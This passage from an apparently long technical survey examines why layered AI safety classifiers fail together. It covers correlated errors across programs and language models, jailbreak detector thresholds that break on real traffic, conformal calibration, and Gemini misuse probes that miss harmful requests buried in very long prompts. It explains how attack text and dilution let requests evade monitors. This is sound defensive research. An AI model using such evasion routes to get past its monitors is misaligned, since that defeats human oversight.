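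Littlewood and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify assuming a negative covariance in a real application. When Littlewood and Miller calculated the correlation from experimental data, it was positive in one experiment and negative in another, rather contrived one. Even so, if two methods are equally good, a pair of layers that uses both should on average beat a pair that uses one method twice. But if the second layer is much weaker, it may miss more of the inputs that are hard for the first layer than another layer of the better design would, even if it is very different from the first.

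Deliberate diversity also has drawbacks. Airbus used diverse software in its A320, A330 and A340 aircraft. Boeing decided against it for the 777 because keeping the teams apart would have restricted the communication between software and system engineers that helps guard against mistakes in the requirements. Testing can also reduce diversity. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how debugging makes each version more reliable while possibly making the versions more alike. Two classifiers could converge in this way if developers retrain both on the same list of missed requests.

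The same mathematics applies to hardware. Littlewood's *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* shows that when the failure probability of redundant components varies with the operating environment, they fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. For example, two pumps may both be more likely to fail in extreme heat. For this reason, NRC guidance on plant changes includes checking whether a change could introduce a new common cause of failure.

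### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) reports the classic test of independence. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine wrote 27 programs from one specification without discussing the work with each other. Each program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each had to pass 200 random tests before entering the experiment.

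Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program. Six programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed together on about 127 inputs. Knight and Leveson counted 1,255 such inputs, about ten times as many and about 100 standard deviations above the prediction. Exactly two programs failed on 551 of these inputs, three failed on 343, and eight failed on 2.

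Individual pairs of programs could be much worse than the tenfold average. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs and one Irvine program failed on 936. If their failures were independent, we would expect less than one joint failure, but the Irvine program failed on all 323 inputs where the Virginia program failed. Using both would have been no better than using the Virginia program alone.

About half of the 45 faults affected two or more programs. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is mathematically equivalent but gives wrong answers in borderline cases on a computer with limited precision. More than one programmer tested whether three points lie on a line by checking for an angle of zero and forgot that 180 degrees also counts. In the initial analysis, every common fault affected programs from both universities, so a shared teacher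 or classroom does not explain the overlap. Knight and Leveson also ruled out the specification as the cause, since earlier researchers had debugged it, and suggested that some parts of a problem may simply be harder for everyone.

Redundancy still helped, since the average single program failed on about 700 inputs in a million and the average majority vote of three programs failed on about 40. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, the average vote would have failed on about one. Littlewood and colleagues add that some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

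### The dispute over the result

Algirdas Avizienis, who had proposed this kind of redundant programming with Chen, rejected the experiment, as did several of his former students. They called the programming process casual and the acceptance tests too small. They also said their own work at UCLA had given different results, with only one identical pair among 82 faults that programmers removed before acceptance.

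In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. They found no evidence that the UCLA team had tested whether programs fail independently, because the team counted identical faults rather than joint failures. Different faults can cause failures on the same input, and in Knight and Leveson's programs seemingly unrelated faults often did. They also cited a NASA experiment with 20 programs from four universities, in which a group that included one of the critics also rejected the hypothesis that programs fail independently.

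Another objection, from Avizienis's former student Mark Joseph, concerned the definition of failure. He argued that a redundant system gives a wrong result only when several programs produce similar wrong outputs, since a voter can detect outputs that differ. This has some merit for a program with 241 outputs, although Knight and Leveson replied that a system also fails if it produces no answer when it needs one. The objection doesn't apply to a pair of filters, because if both miss a harmful request, they have given the same wrong answer by letting it through.

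The critics could still be right that a stricter development process would reduce joint failures, but they offered no controlled comparison to show it. In 2005, Cai, Lyu (one of the earlier critics) and Vouk still called the correlation of faults a debatable topic in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*. Knight and Leveson had claimed only that independence did not hold for their particular problem, and the evidence strongly supports that claim.

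### The experiment repeated with coding agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original specification to AI coding agents. They used combinations of five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, of which 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. On a million random inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

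Changing the programming language made almost no difference to which inputs were hard. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a blog post, counts 426 inputs on which at least two Pascal programs failed, 424 for Python and 424 for Rust. Across all the programs, there were 429 inputs on which two or more failed, so at least 416 of these caused joint failures within each of the three languages.

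Voting helped here too, though less than it had with the students' programs. The average number of failures fell from 387 for one program to 131 for a group of three. Ron and colleagues tried all 17,296 possible groups of three, and 11,844 of them never failed. The rest must have averaged about 416 failures, more than the average for a single program, partly because the worst programs are concentrated in those groups. A developer who picks three programs at random has about a two in three chance of getting a group with no observed failures, and otherwise may gain nothing.

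### Shared errors among language models

Several studies have measured whether language models make the same mistakes when they answer questions, which matters when safety layers are themselves language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared many pairs of models on two collections of benchmark results and a set of résumés. When both models in a pair were wrong, they often gave the same wrong answer, and more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. A developer who replaces two weak layers with two strong ones may therefore have fewer misses overall, but a larger share of the remaining misses may be common to both layers.

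*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. When models failed on a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. All 15 were wrong on 1.6% of questions, or about one in 62. If 15 models failed independently and each was wrong half the time, all 15 would be wrong on about one question in 33,000.

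Errors that models share may also come with high confidence. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with three of Anthropic's Claude models on 46 hard science questions, and all four models got six of the questions wrong. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model shared a wrong answer, both tended to give it consistently across samples. A human reviewer who saw only the uncertain cases would miss many of these errors. The sample is small, though, and at least one of the comparisons with chance was not statistically significant.

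For safety layers, how often two models fail on the same question matters as well as whether they give the same wrong answer. Two models could always choose the same wrong option when both fail, yet rarely fail on the same question. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a measure that covers both. Among pairs of answers in which at least one model is wrong, it calculates the share in which both give the same wrong answer. It then compares this share with a baseline that accounts for each model's error rate and how popular each wrong answer is among other models. A filter can miss an input in only one way, so for two filters the share is the number of inputs both miss divided by the number at least one misses. This is 68% for the two layers in the table, and would be 0.5% if they were independent.

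Evidence on guard models, which judge whether a request or an answer is harmful, is less direct. *Poly-Guard* (2025) tested a range of them on content that breaks different platforms' rules. On Instagram's rules, the average F1 score, which combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are correct and equals 1 for a perfect classifier, was 0.715 for hate speech and 0.273 for identity misrepresentation. Across all social media content, the models detected 47.9% of the unsafe examples on average. These averages do not show whether the models miss the same messages, but the average over many models within one category is close to what Eckhardt and Lee meant by difficulty, and it clearly varies between categories.

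Average miss rates by category give a lower bound on the variance term, because differences within categories can only add to it. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that two classifiers each miss 6 of 96 English requests and all 4 Icelandic ones. Each misses 10% overall, so multiplying their miss rates predicts that 1% of requests get past both. Even if their English failures are independent, 4.4% get past both, and nearly all of those are Icelandic.

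### Base models, training data and labels

A shared base model is the easiest cause to identify, provided developers disclose it. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, two of Meta's Llama models, one of which adds vision to a related language model, gave the same answer on 97% of the questions both got wrong. A Google model and a model from the company Writer, which have no publicly stated connection, did so on 99.87%. Buying layers from two vendors therefore doesn't guarantee two different base models. The characteristics the study recorded explain 34% to 62% of the variation in how strongly models' errors agree, but these associations don't prove what caused the agreement.

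The influence of training data is harder to isolate because commercial models also differ in architecture and training method, and their data overlap to an unknown extent. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) varies the model, programming language and prompt across 224 problems, which can separate the effects of those three choices. Isolating the effect of training data would require training otherwise identical models on different data. Ron and colleagues trace many of the joint failures they found to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification, but they also list shared training data and related models as possible influences.

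Faulty labels can make models appear to share an error. If the answer key is wrong, every model that gives the right answer is marked as failing. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* lists flawed questions as one possible explanation for its results, alongside shared biases from training and shared misconceptions. Knight and Leveson's experiment is less vulnerable to this problem because six programs agreed with the reference program on all one million inputs. A mistake in the reference program could have gone unnoticed only if all six had made the same mistake.

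Labels can also hide shared errors. Suppose two guard models were trained on examples in which labellers had wrongly marked some type of harmful request as harmless. Both models will let those requests through, and a test set labelled under the same rules will count both as correct. To detect this, someone must relabel a sample under different rules without seeing the original labels.

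## Experiments that move an alarm threshold to new traffic

A threshold keeps its false positive rate only if harmless inputs score as they did in the calibration set. Developers often build that set from curated instructions, which are free to download and almost certainly harmless, and then apply the threshold to real users' inputs. If those inputs differ from the curated instructions, the false positive rate can change even if attackers do nothing new.

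### Thresholds set on curated prompts

*Beyond AUROC*, the study of jailbreak detectors mentioned earlier, measured the size of this change. It tested four detectors that read signals inside the chat model they protect:

- MTK places a prompt among 1,600 reference prompts, half of them harmless and half harmful, and records at each layer of the model which kind lies nearest. It raises an alarm when the resulting pattern is unusual for a harmless prompt.
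- GradSafe compares the gradients that a prompt produces in the model with those of known safe and unsafe prompts.
- HiddenDetect looks in the model's hidden states for signals associated with refusing a request.
- An *activation probe* is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. The study trained one on MTK's 1,600 reference prompts.

For comparison, the study included a detector that does not use these signals and instead flags text with high *perplexity*, meaning text to which a language model assigns low probability.

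The study ran all five detectors on four open chat models (Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral and Vicuna) against twelve families of published jailbreaks. It set each threshold for a 5% false positive rate on 200 prompts from Dolly, a public collection of instructions for training chatbots. It then applied the thresholds to 500 harmless prompts each from ToxicChat and WildChat, two collections of real chatbot traffic.

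MTK, the main detector in the study, flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of the harmless ToxicChat prompts, depending on the chat model. At those rates, a service with a million harmless requests would get 116,000 to 272,000 false alarms, rather than the 50,000 (5%) its developer had planned for. The activation probe, GradSafe and the perplexity detector also exceeded 5% on ToxicChat with all four chat models, and HiddenDetect did so with three. On WildChat, 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and chat model exceeded 5%.

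Chance explains only a little of this. With 200 calibration prompts, a threshold set for 5% could produce a measured rate of up to about 9% by chance, but most of the combinations exceeded that even after a correction for the number of comparisons. The small calibration set doesn't explain it either, because MTK's rate was closer to its budget when the study calibrated it on equally few ToxicChat prompts. Removing WildChat prompts with obvious signs of a jailbreak also changed very little.

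For MTK and the activation probe, part of the cause is that 300 of the 800 harmless reference prompts also came from Dolly. The study removed duplicates, but new Dolly prompts still resemble the reference prompts and look especially harmless, so a threshold set on them is too low for prompts from other sources. Thresholds transferred better, though not perfectly, between the two collections of real traffic.

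The experiment shows what would happen to an operator who calibrated MTK on curated prompts. It does not mean that MTK's developers reported the wrong numbers. Their evaluation used harmless prompts from ToxicChat, and their released code leaves out the procedure for choosing a threshold.

### The cost of restoring the false positive rate

The obvious fix is to recalibrate the thresholds on real traffic. When the study chose MTK's thresholds using about 1,000 ToxicChat prompts, its false positive rate on other ToxicChat prompts fell back to between 3.2% and 5.4%. But a higher threshold also lets more attacks through. The Llama-2 results show how much each detector's performance had depended on exceeding its false positive budget.

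| Detector on Llama-2 | False positive rate on ToxicChat, Dolly threshold | Mean detection rate, Dolly threshold | Mean detection rate, ToxicChat threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6% | 96.5% | 57.0% |
| Activation probe | 19.8% | 95.4% | 70.5% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% | 77.5% | 69.7% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 62.0% | 48.8% |
| Perplexity | 16.2% | 34.3% | 25.2% |

MTK appears to be the best of the five detectors with the Dolly thresholds, but it comes third with thresholds that meet the budget on real traffic. An operator who looked only at detection rates would not notice the problem, because a threshold that is too low raises the detection rate.

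A threshold moved to new traffic can also be too high. On Mistral, HiddenDetect flagged only 2.6% of ToxicChat prompts with the threshold calibrated on Dolly, so recalibration lowered the threshold and raised the detection rate from 3.7% to 9.4%.

### High areas under the curve with low detection rates

A false positive rate of 5% is still far too high for a service where nearly all requests are harmless, so the study also set thresholds for a 1% rate. At that rate, the best internal detector caught only 41.6% of attacks on average across the twelve families. Yet a different detector reached a mean area under the ROC curve of 0.962. Both detectors ran on Llama-3.

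| Detector on Llama-3 | Mean area under the ROC curve | Mean detection rate, 1% budget | Mean detection rate, 5% budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 0.962 | 17.4% | 74.2% |
| GradSafe | 0.947 | 20.0% | 64.6% |
| Activation probe | 0.938 | 41.6% | 68.3% |
| Perplexity | 0.595 | 16.0% | 23.3% |
| HiddenDetect | 0.591 | 1.2% | 8.5% |

The area averages the detection rate over every possible false positive rate from 0 to 100%, and the part below 1% makes up only a hundredth of that range. If a detector catches a share t of attacks at a false positive rate of α, its area can still be as high as

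1 − α(1 − t).

With α at 1%, this limit is never below 0.99, so an area of 0.962 is compatible with any detection rate from zero (as in the earlier example) to about 97%. A higher detection rate would require a larger area. The perplexity detector's area is not much higher than guessing would give, but it catches almost as many attacks as MTK on the 1% budget, because it gives very high scores to a few kinds of attack and is nearly useless against the rest.

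Detection can be low despite a high area under the curve, most easily when the attacks in a family all get similar scores. Against one family, MTK on Llama-2 had an area of 0.942. It caught 11.4% of the family's prompts at a false positive rate of 5.4% and all of them at 7.6%. Those rates differ by eleven of the 500 harmless test prompts. The other 88.6% of the family scored in a narrow band just below the threshold for the 5.4% rate, higher than more than 90% of harmless prompts.

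On Llama-3, MTK had an area under the ROC curve of 0.918 against the same family of attacks, but it caught one prompt in 500 at the 5% false-positive rate. If the scores of attacks and harmless prompts had followed bell curves of equal width, that area would have implied a detection rate of about 63%.

The prompts in this family all contained the same harmful request, which might have explained their similar scores. The study therefore built 850 prompts with different requests and the same kind of attack text. MTK caught 11.2% of them on Llama-2, 0.7% on Llama-3 and 1.8% on Vicuna. Without the attack text, it caught 93.5% of the requests on Llama-2 and 96.9% on Llama-3, so on those two models the attack text hid requests that MTK would otherwise have caught.

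Of the 16 pairs of internal detector and chat model, 11 had at least one sizeable attack family with an area of 0.85 or more but a detection rate below 20% on the 5% budget. Nine pairs still had one when the family just described was left out.

A low detection rate can also mean that the detector ranks the attacks badly. HiddenDetect on Llama-3 had an area under the ROC curve of 0.09 against the same family, so it usually scored these attacks as less suspicious than harmless prompts. Moving the threshold cannot fix that. When the ranking is good and the scores fall just short of the threshold, an operator can lower the threshold to catch more of the attacks, with more false alarms. Readers can't tell these two problems apart if a developer reports only an average detection rate.

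### Changing the reference examples

MTK's scores depend on its 1,600 reference prompts as well as on the model it monitors. When the study repeatedly redrew the reference prompts and kept everything else fixed, including the test prompts, MTK's detection of one attack family on Mistral ranged from 0% to 100%, while its overall area under the curve hardly changed. The random seed that came with the released code gave the highest mean area under the curve of about 50 seeds on three of the chat models and the second highest on the fourth. The study offers no reason for this. An evaluation with one fixed seed would have missed most of the variation between seeds.

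The study then replaced 200 of the 800 harmful reference prompts with prompts that resembled the missed family, to try to close the gap. On Llama-3, MTK's detection of that family rose from 0.2% to 100%, while its mean detection of the other eleven fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, the same change lowered detection of the targeted family from 43.8% to 32.4% and detection of the others from 47.2% to 9.5%. Replacing the same 200 prompts with ordinary harmful ones had much smaller effects. A developer who patches a detector against a new attack therefore has to retest it on all the earlier attacks.

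### Old models and attackers who do not adapt

All four chat models date from 2023 and 2024 and have seven or eight billion parameters, so the exact rates are weak evidence about detectors on much larger current models. The study also adapted HiddenDetect and had to port GradSafe to three of the four models, so the versions it tested differ slightly from the originals.

The attackers in the study sent published jailbreak prompts and did not try to evade the detector. Detection rates should be lower against a determined attacker who can probe the detector and adjust their prompts.

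The figures count attack prompts, many of which would have caused no harm. In a manual audit of 40 answers that an automated grader had marked as harmful, only three contained something a person could act on. The measurements on the 1% budget are also coarse, because 1% of 500 harmless prompts is five prompts. The actual false positive rates ranged from 0.4% to 2%.

None of this weakens the main finding that thresholds failed to transfer to new traffic. The failure appeared with detectors of very different designs, on two independent collections of real traffic, and without any adversary. Its size on another system is unknown, but an operator can measure it with little effort by running the detector on a sample of recent harmless traffic.

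### Fixed thresholds in other monitors

A learned monitor for images shows a related weakness. In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) built a monitor that predicts when an object detector has missed a person. It compares the detector's internal features with those of a general-purpose vision model and rejects the image if they differ too much. The researchers set the threshold on ordinary photographs so that the monitor would reject 5% of the images the detector had handled correctly, and kept that threshold for six other kinds of image.

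| Images | People detected, no monitor | People detected in accepted images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 64.3% | 84.5% |
| Rain, snow and fog | 66.1% | 71.4% |
| Cartoons | 13.2% | 19.3% |
| Tattoos | 9.5% | 11.9% |
| Average of all six shifted kinds | 29.1% | 34.2% |

On ordinary photographs, the monitor cuts the share of missed people in accepted images by 57%. On the shifted images, it cuts it by only about 7% on average, and the detector still misses about two in three people in the images the monitor accepts. These results contradict the paper's conclusion, which claims 85% recall on both familiar and novel images.

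These figures do not show whether the threshold, the scores or both were bad, because Zimmermann and colleagues do not report how many images the monitor rejected in each group. The scores did become less informative, as the area under the curve for telling safe images from unsafe ones fell from 0.929 to 0.803. Generic novelty detectors, which flag any unfamiliar image, made almost no difference on ordinary photographs but beat the specialised monitor on sketches and handmade objects. On images that strange, unfamiliarity is itself a fair sign that the object detector will fail.

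In *SpecGuard* (Wen, Salem and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, the threshold was the main problem. *SpecGuard* looks for hidden malicious behaviour in a language model by checking how often the model accepts words proposed by a smaller one, a step that many services already use to speed up their answers. On clean traffic, the average acceptance rate was about 0.68 for summaries and 0.83 for mathematics problems, so a threshold tuned on one workload is wrong for the other. Within each workload, the area under the curve stayed between 0.874 and 1.000. Wen and colleagues conclude that operators should keep the same detector and recalibrate it on recent traffic. That is reasonable, but the MTK results show that an area of 0.874 does not guarantee useful detection on a strict budget.

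Recalibration helps less when the classifier gives missed attacks very low scores. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) tested three detectors of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text the model reads. It set each detector's threshold at a 1% false positive rate, then kept the thresholds fixed on other kinds of attack. Miss rates ranged from 1% to 97%, and the detectors gave the missed attacks an average attack probability of 1% or less. A lower threshold could catch such attacks without raising many false alarms only if harmless inputs scored even lower.

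A common check would have overlooked these misses because it averages the gap between a classifier's scores and observed frequencies over all test inputs. By this measure, one of the detectors had an error of only 0.06 overall, but 0.91 on attacks alone. Attacks made up 60 of the 838 test inputs, so they could add at most 0.07 to the average. Biswas proves that, in general, m confident misses among N inputs can add at most m/N.

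### Conformal prediction

The experiments above chose their thresholds by simple counting. *Split conformal prediction* is a counting method with a guarantee. It is called split because the developer keeps calibration examples separate from training examples.

Suppose the calibration set holds m harmless examples and the false positive budget is α. The developer sorts their scores from lowest to highest and takes as the threshold the score at position

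⌈(m + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 200 examples and a 5% budget this is position 191, which leaves nine examples above the threshold. The guarantee follows from a simple symmetry. If the new harmless input is just another draw from the same source, its score is equally likely to take any of the 201 places in the combined ranking. It lies above the threshold in ten of them, so the chance of a false positive is at most 10/201, or just under 5%.

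The method assumes *exchangeability*, which means that every ordering of the calibration examples and the new input is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this assumption. The method needs no assumption about the shape of the score distribution or the quality of the classifier, so even a detector that gave random scores would stay within its false-alarm budget. For the same reason, the guarantee does not cover how many attacks the detector catches.

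The guarantee also holds only on average, over possible calibration sets and all kinds of harmless input, so a detector could stay within a 5% false-alarm budget overall while flagging every harmless request in Icelandic. For a budget of α, the guarantee requires at least 1/α − 1 calibration examples, which is 19 for 5% and 99 for 1%.

Conformal prediction would not have fixed the problem with the thresholds set on Dolly. It would have left nine of the 200 Dolly prompts above the threshold instead of ten, and MTK would have flagged nearly as much of the real traffic as before. Conformal prediction's guarantee does not cover ToxicChat prompts because they are not exchangeable with Dolly prompts.

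Exchangeability can fail even when the source of the data stays the same. *ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) describes a monitor that checks predictions of how long an engine will last. It examines overlapping windows of sensor readings, each sharing 29 of its 30 cycles with the next, and compares each new prediction with earlier accepted ones. One wrongly rejected window can therefore cause more rejections. When the researchers calibrated the monitor on individual windows with a 5% false-alarm budget, it flagged 14% of clean windows on one set of engines.

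They fixed this by treating each engine's whole history as one example. They ran the monitor from start to finish on each calibration engine, recorded the share of windows it flagged, and chose a threshold that kept the average share within the budget. The monitor then flagged 2.7% of all clean test windows. The fix assumes that new engines resemble the calibration engines and requires at least 19 complete histories for a 5% budget. Messages in a chatbot conversation depend on each other in much the same way, so a monitor that remembers earlier messages would need to be calibrated on whole conversations.

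### Reweighting the calibration set

If the mix of harmless inputs has changed, a developer can try to correct the threshold without labelling any new examples. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, describes the usual method, which Tibshirani and colleagues proposed in 2019. It gives each calibration example a weight wᵢ equal to its density ratio, as in the earlier correction of the miss rate, and gives the new input a weight w by the same rule. The threshold is then the smallest score q for which

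(sum of wᵢ over calibration examples with score at most q) / (w + sum of all wᵢ) ≥ 1 − α.

With all weights equal to 1, this gives the ordinary conformal threshold.

Suppose 180 of the 200 calibration prompts are short instructions and 20 are long messages, while real traffic contains equal numbers of each. The density ratio is 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, for the short prompts and 0.5/0.1, or 5, for the long ones. If the long messages get the highest scores, the 5% budget allows only one of them above the threshold, compared with nine without weights. The corrected threshold is higher, as it should be, but it now depends on the two highest scores in the set.

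The guarantee holds for the new traffic under three conditions. The probability of each label given the input must stay the same, the calibration set must contain some of every kind of input now in use, and the density ratios must be correct. An attacker who invents a new kind of request violates the second condition. Even without an attacker, nobody knows the true ratios for text, so the developer has to estimate them.

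### Detecting a shift in live traffic

An operator also has to know when to recalibrate. Leong tested an alarm that uses only a classifier's scores. It compares the last 100 or 200 scores with a reference sample from the start of the stream, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic. This statistic is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, so if 10% of the reference scores and 45% of the recent scores are above 0.5, it is at least 0.35. The alarm goes off when the statistic passes a limit that it rarely exceeded in streams with no shift.

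The experiment covered four safety classifiers and five kinds of shift, such as paraphrased harmful prompts, mixed languages and collected jailbreaks. Each run had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 shifted ones. Leong counted a detection only if the alarm went off after the change and did not go off on a matching stream without a change. The alarm met both conditions in 694 of 800 runs, or 86.8%. With the shorter window, detection took about 40 prompts on average. The alarm missed no shifts, and all 106 failures were false alarms, either before the change or on the matching stream.

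These shifts were easy to detect because the stream switched in a single step from entirely harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones. In a simulation of partial shifts, the alarm detected the shift in at least 80% of streams only when shifted prompts made up about 20% of the traffic or more. The harmful requests in the earlier example make up 0.01% of the traffic, and the move towards Icelandic involves 36 requests in a million, so an alarm of this kind would never detect either.

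Leong documents other problems with the data. In one of the five shifts, the software cut off long prompts, so 200 of the 300 examples contained only harmless text. In another, up to a fifth of the paraphrases were refusals by the model asked to write them. The streams used to measure false alarms also overlapped with those used to set the limit. The work is a single-author preprint, and no other group has repeated it.

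False alarms are a serious obstacle in practice. In the main experiment, the alarm went off on between 2% and 9.5% of the 500-prompt streams that contained no shift, depending on the classifier. A service with a million requests a day handles 2,000 streams of that length, so even the lowest rate would mean about 40 false alarms a day.

Mixed traffic makes this worse. Leong tested one of the classifiers on harmless prompts from five sources, including code, creative writing and long conversations, with the limit still set using only one source. The false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Setting the limit on a representative mixture lowered the rate to 2.6%. The shift alarm has its own calibration set and failed in the same way as the detectors it might be used to monitor. The test was lenient because it left out every harmless prompt that the classifier had scored as unsafe, including 62%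 of the creative writing.

### Score shifts and accuracy

A shift in scores does not by itself show a loss of accuracy, because accuracy depends on which inputs are harmful and the alarm uses only scores. Suppose a classifier flags 100 of the last 1,000 requests. The miss rate is 0% if there were 100 harmful requests and it caught them all, but 50% if there were 200 and it caught half. The scores can be identical in both cases.

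The scores can therefore change while the classifier works perfectly. If harmful requests become more common and the classifier recognises them all, high scores also become more common and set off the alarm. This may have happened in most of the runs in Leong's experiment, because harmful prompts replaced harmless ones.

A classifier's accuracy can also collapse while its scores stay the same, because attacks that fool it make harmful prompts score like harmless ones. Leong took 22 harmful prompts that an attack program had altered until one of the classifiers scored them as safe, and streamed them to that classifier. Most scored about 0.01, as ordinary harmless prompts do, and the alarm missed the change in 38 of 40 runs. A different classifier gave most of the same prompts high scores, but there were so few prompts that its alarm went off in only 14 of 40 runs.

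Measuring accuracy requires labeling recent traffic. This is practical for the false positive rate, because nearly all requests are harmless and a few hundred labels give a fair estimate. It is much harder for the miss rate. In the earlier example, the classifier misses 10 harmful requests in a million, so a reviewer who labels 10,000 unflagged requests has about a 10% chance of finding even one. A shift alarm can still usefully prompt the operator to collect labels, provided the operator does not treat the absence of an alarm as evidence that the classifier is still accurate.

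### Density ratios that collapse

Leong also tested whether reweighting could repair the classifiers after a shift. This experiment used conformal prediction, which gives each input a *prediction set* containing every label that is plausible at the chosen confidence level. The system makes a decision if the set has one label and abstains if it has both or neither. The target was 90% *coverage*, meaning that the set contains the true label for 90% of inputs.

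To estimate the density ratios, Leong trained a simple model to distinguish the 300 calibration inputs from recent ones, using the classifier's internal representation of each input. Calibration inputs that looked more like recent ones got higher weights, within limits of 0.1 and 10. For three of the four classifiers, the model separated the two groups perfectly, so every calibration input got the minimum weight of 0.1. Because equal weights cancel out, reweighting had almost no effect. For one of these three, Llama Guard, coverage on paraphrased prompts had fallen from 89% to 17.5%, and reweighting raised it to only 19%. For the fourth classifier, reweighting raised coverage from 39.5% to 78.5%.

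An operator could easily miss this failure. The rule of thumb for the effective size of a weighted sample gives 300 equal weights an effective size of 300, the highest possible, so the collapsed weights look like those of a good calibration set with no shift to correct.

One cause is that these classifiers represent each input with between 768 and 4,096 numbers. With that many dimensions and only a few hundred inputs, a model can find a boundary between almost any two groups. Leong checked this for one of the affected classifiers by randomly splitting inputs from a single source into two halves. The model told the halves apart with 94% accuracy on the inputs it had been trained on, but did no better than chance on other inputs. Even so, 30% of the weights fell to the minimum.

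Compressing the representations to 32 numbers raised coverage on collected jailbreaks from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma, another guard model. With 128 numbers, the weights for both models collapsed again. Leong did not test whether compression restores coverage on the other kinds of shift.

Even the successful repairs are hard to interpret. All the calibration inputs were harmless and all the inputs after the shift counted as harmful, so the labels had changed along with the text and the conditions for reweighting did not hold. A set that contains both labels always includes the true one, and Leong did not record how often the method returned such sets. Some of the recovered coverage may therefore come from inputs on which the system had stopped choosing between the labels.

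## Experiments that give safety classifiers unfamiliar kinds of input

Recalibrating or reweighting a classifier requires examples of the inputs it now receives, but developers have no examples of a new kind of input before it arrives. Researchers can simulate this by excluding one kind of input from the training and calibration data and then testing the classifier on it.

### Misuse probes for Gemini

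In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested activation probes on unfamiliar kinds of input. They trained the probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash. A probe reads values the model has already computed, so running one costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as asking a language model to judge the prompt. The work has informed the probes Google now runs in its public Gemini services.

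The training data contained about 3,200 examples, nearly all short prompts. Four kinds of input appeared only in the test data: very long harmless prompts, attacks inside equally long prompts, published jailbreaks, and attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories. To make the long prompts, the researchers added public code to a short request until the prompt nearly reached the model's limit of about a million tokens (a token is a word or part of one). They put the harmful request at the start, at the end, or just before the last block of code.

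For each probe, they chose the threshold with the lowest weighted error on a validation set, counting one percentage point of false alarms on ordinary harmless prompts as heavily as ten points of misses. They also trained each probe design 100 times from different random starting points and kept the version with the lowest validation error. The validation set held only short prompts, so neither choice could take performance on long prompts into account.

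The table compares six probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which received each prompt along with an instruction to judge it.

| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Weighted test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 13.69% | 99.13% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Attention probe | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.40% | 1.34% | 1.17% | 2.38% |
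| Rolling-means probe | 8.58% | 3.03% | 1.23% | 2.64% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 11.37% | 1.73% | 13.55% | 8.63% |
| Maximum probe, 20 heads | 9.51% | 0.0% | 82.14% | 38.14% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 8.58% | 6.06% | 0.7% | 2.04% |

The simplest probe, a linear one, caught 86% of short attacks and almost none of the long ones. The paper gives two counts of the long attacks, 1,718 and 436, but nearly all its miss rates for them are multiples of 1/231, so the probe probably caught two long attacks out of 231.

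### How length hides a harmful request

The linear probe multiplies each token's activations by fixed weights to get a score, then averages the scores over the whole prompt. Suppose that the tokens of a harmful request score +4, the tokens of ordinary code score −1, and the probe raises an alarm when the average is above 0. If harmful tokens make up a share f of the prompt, the average is

4f − (1 − f) = 5f − 1,

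which is above 0 only if f is more than 20%. A 50-token request on its own averages +4, and 200 tokens of code are enough to hide it. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the request lifts the average from −1 to −0.9997.

An attention probe learns to give important tokens more weight in the average. Suppose it gives each harmful token 100 times the weight of an ordinary one. In a 500-token prompt, 50 harmful tokens then carry 92% of the total weight, and the probe raises an alarm. In a 900,000-token prompt, the same 50 tokens carry only 0.6%. To reach the 20% needed for an alarm, each would need about 4,500 times the weight of an ordinary token, and training on short prompts does not push the probe toward such an extreme ratio. The real attention probe missed nearly nine in ten of the long attacks.

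### Maxima and their false alarms

A probe that uses the highest token score avoids dilution, because extra text cannot lower a maximum. Kramár and colleagues' version, MultiMax, scores every token in several ways, called heads, and adds up the highest score from each head. With 20 heads, it missed none of the long attacks.

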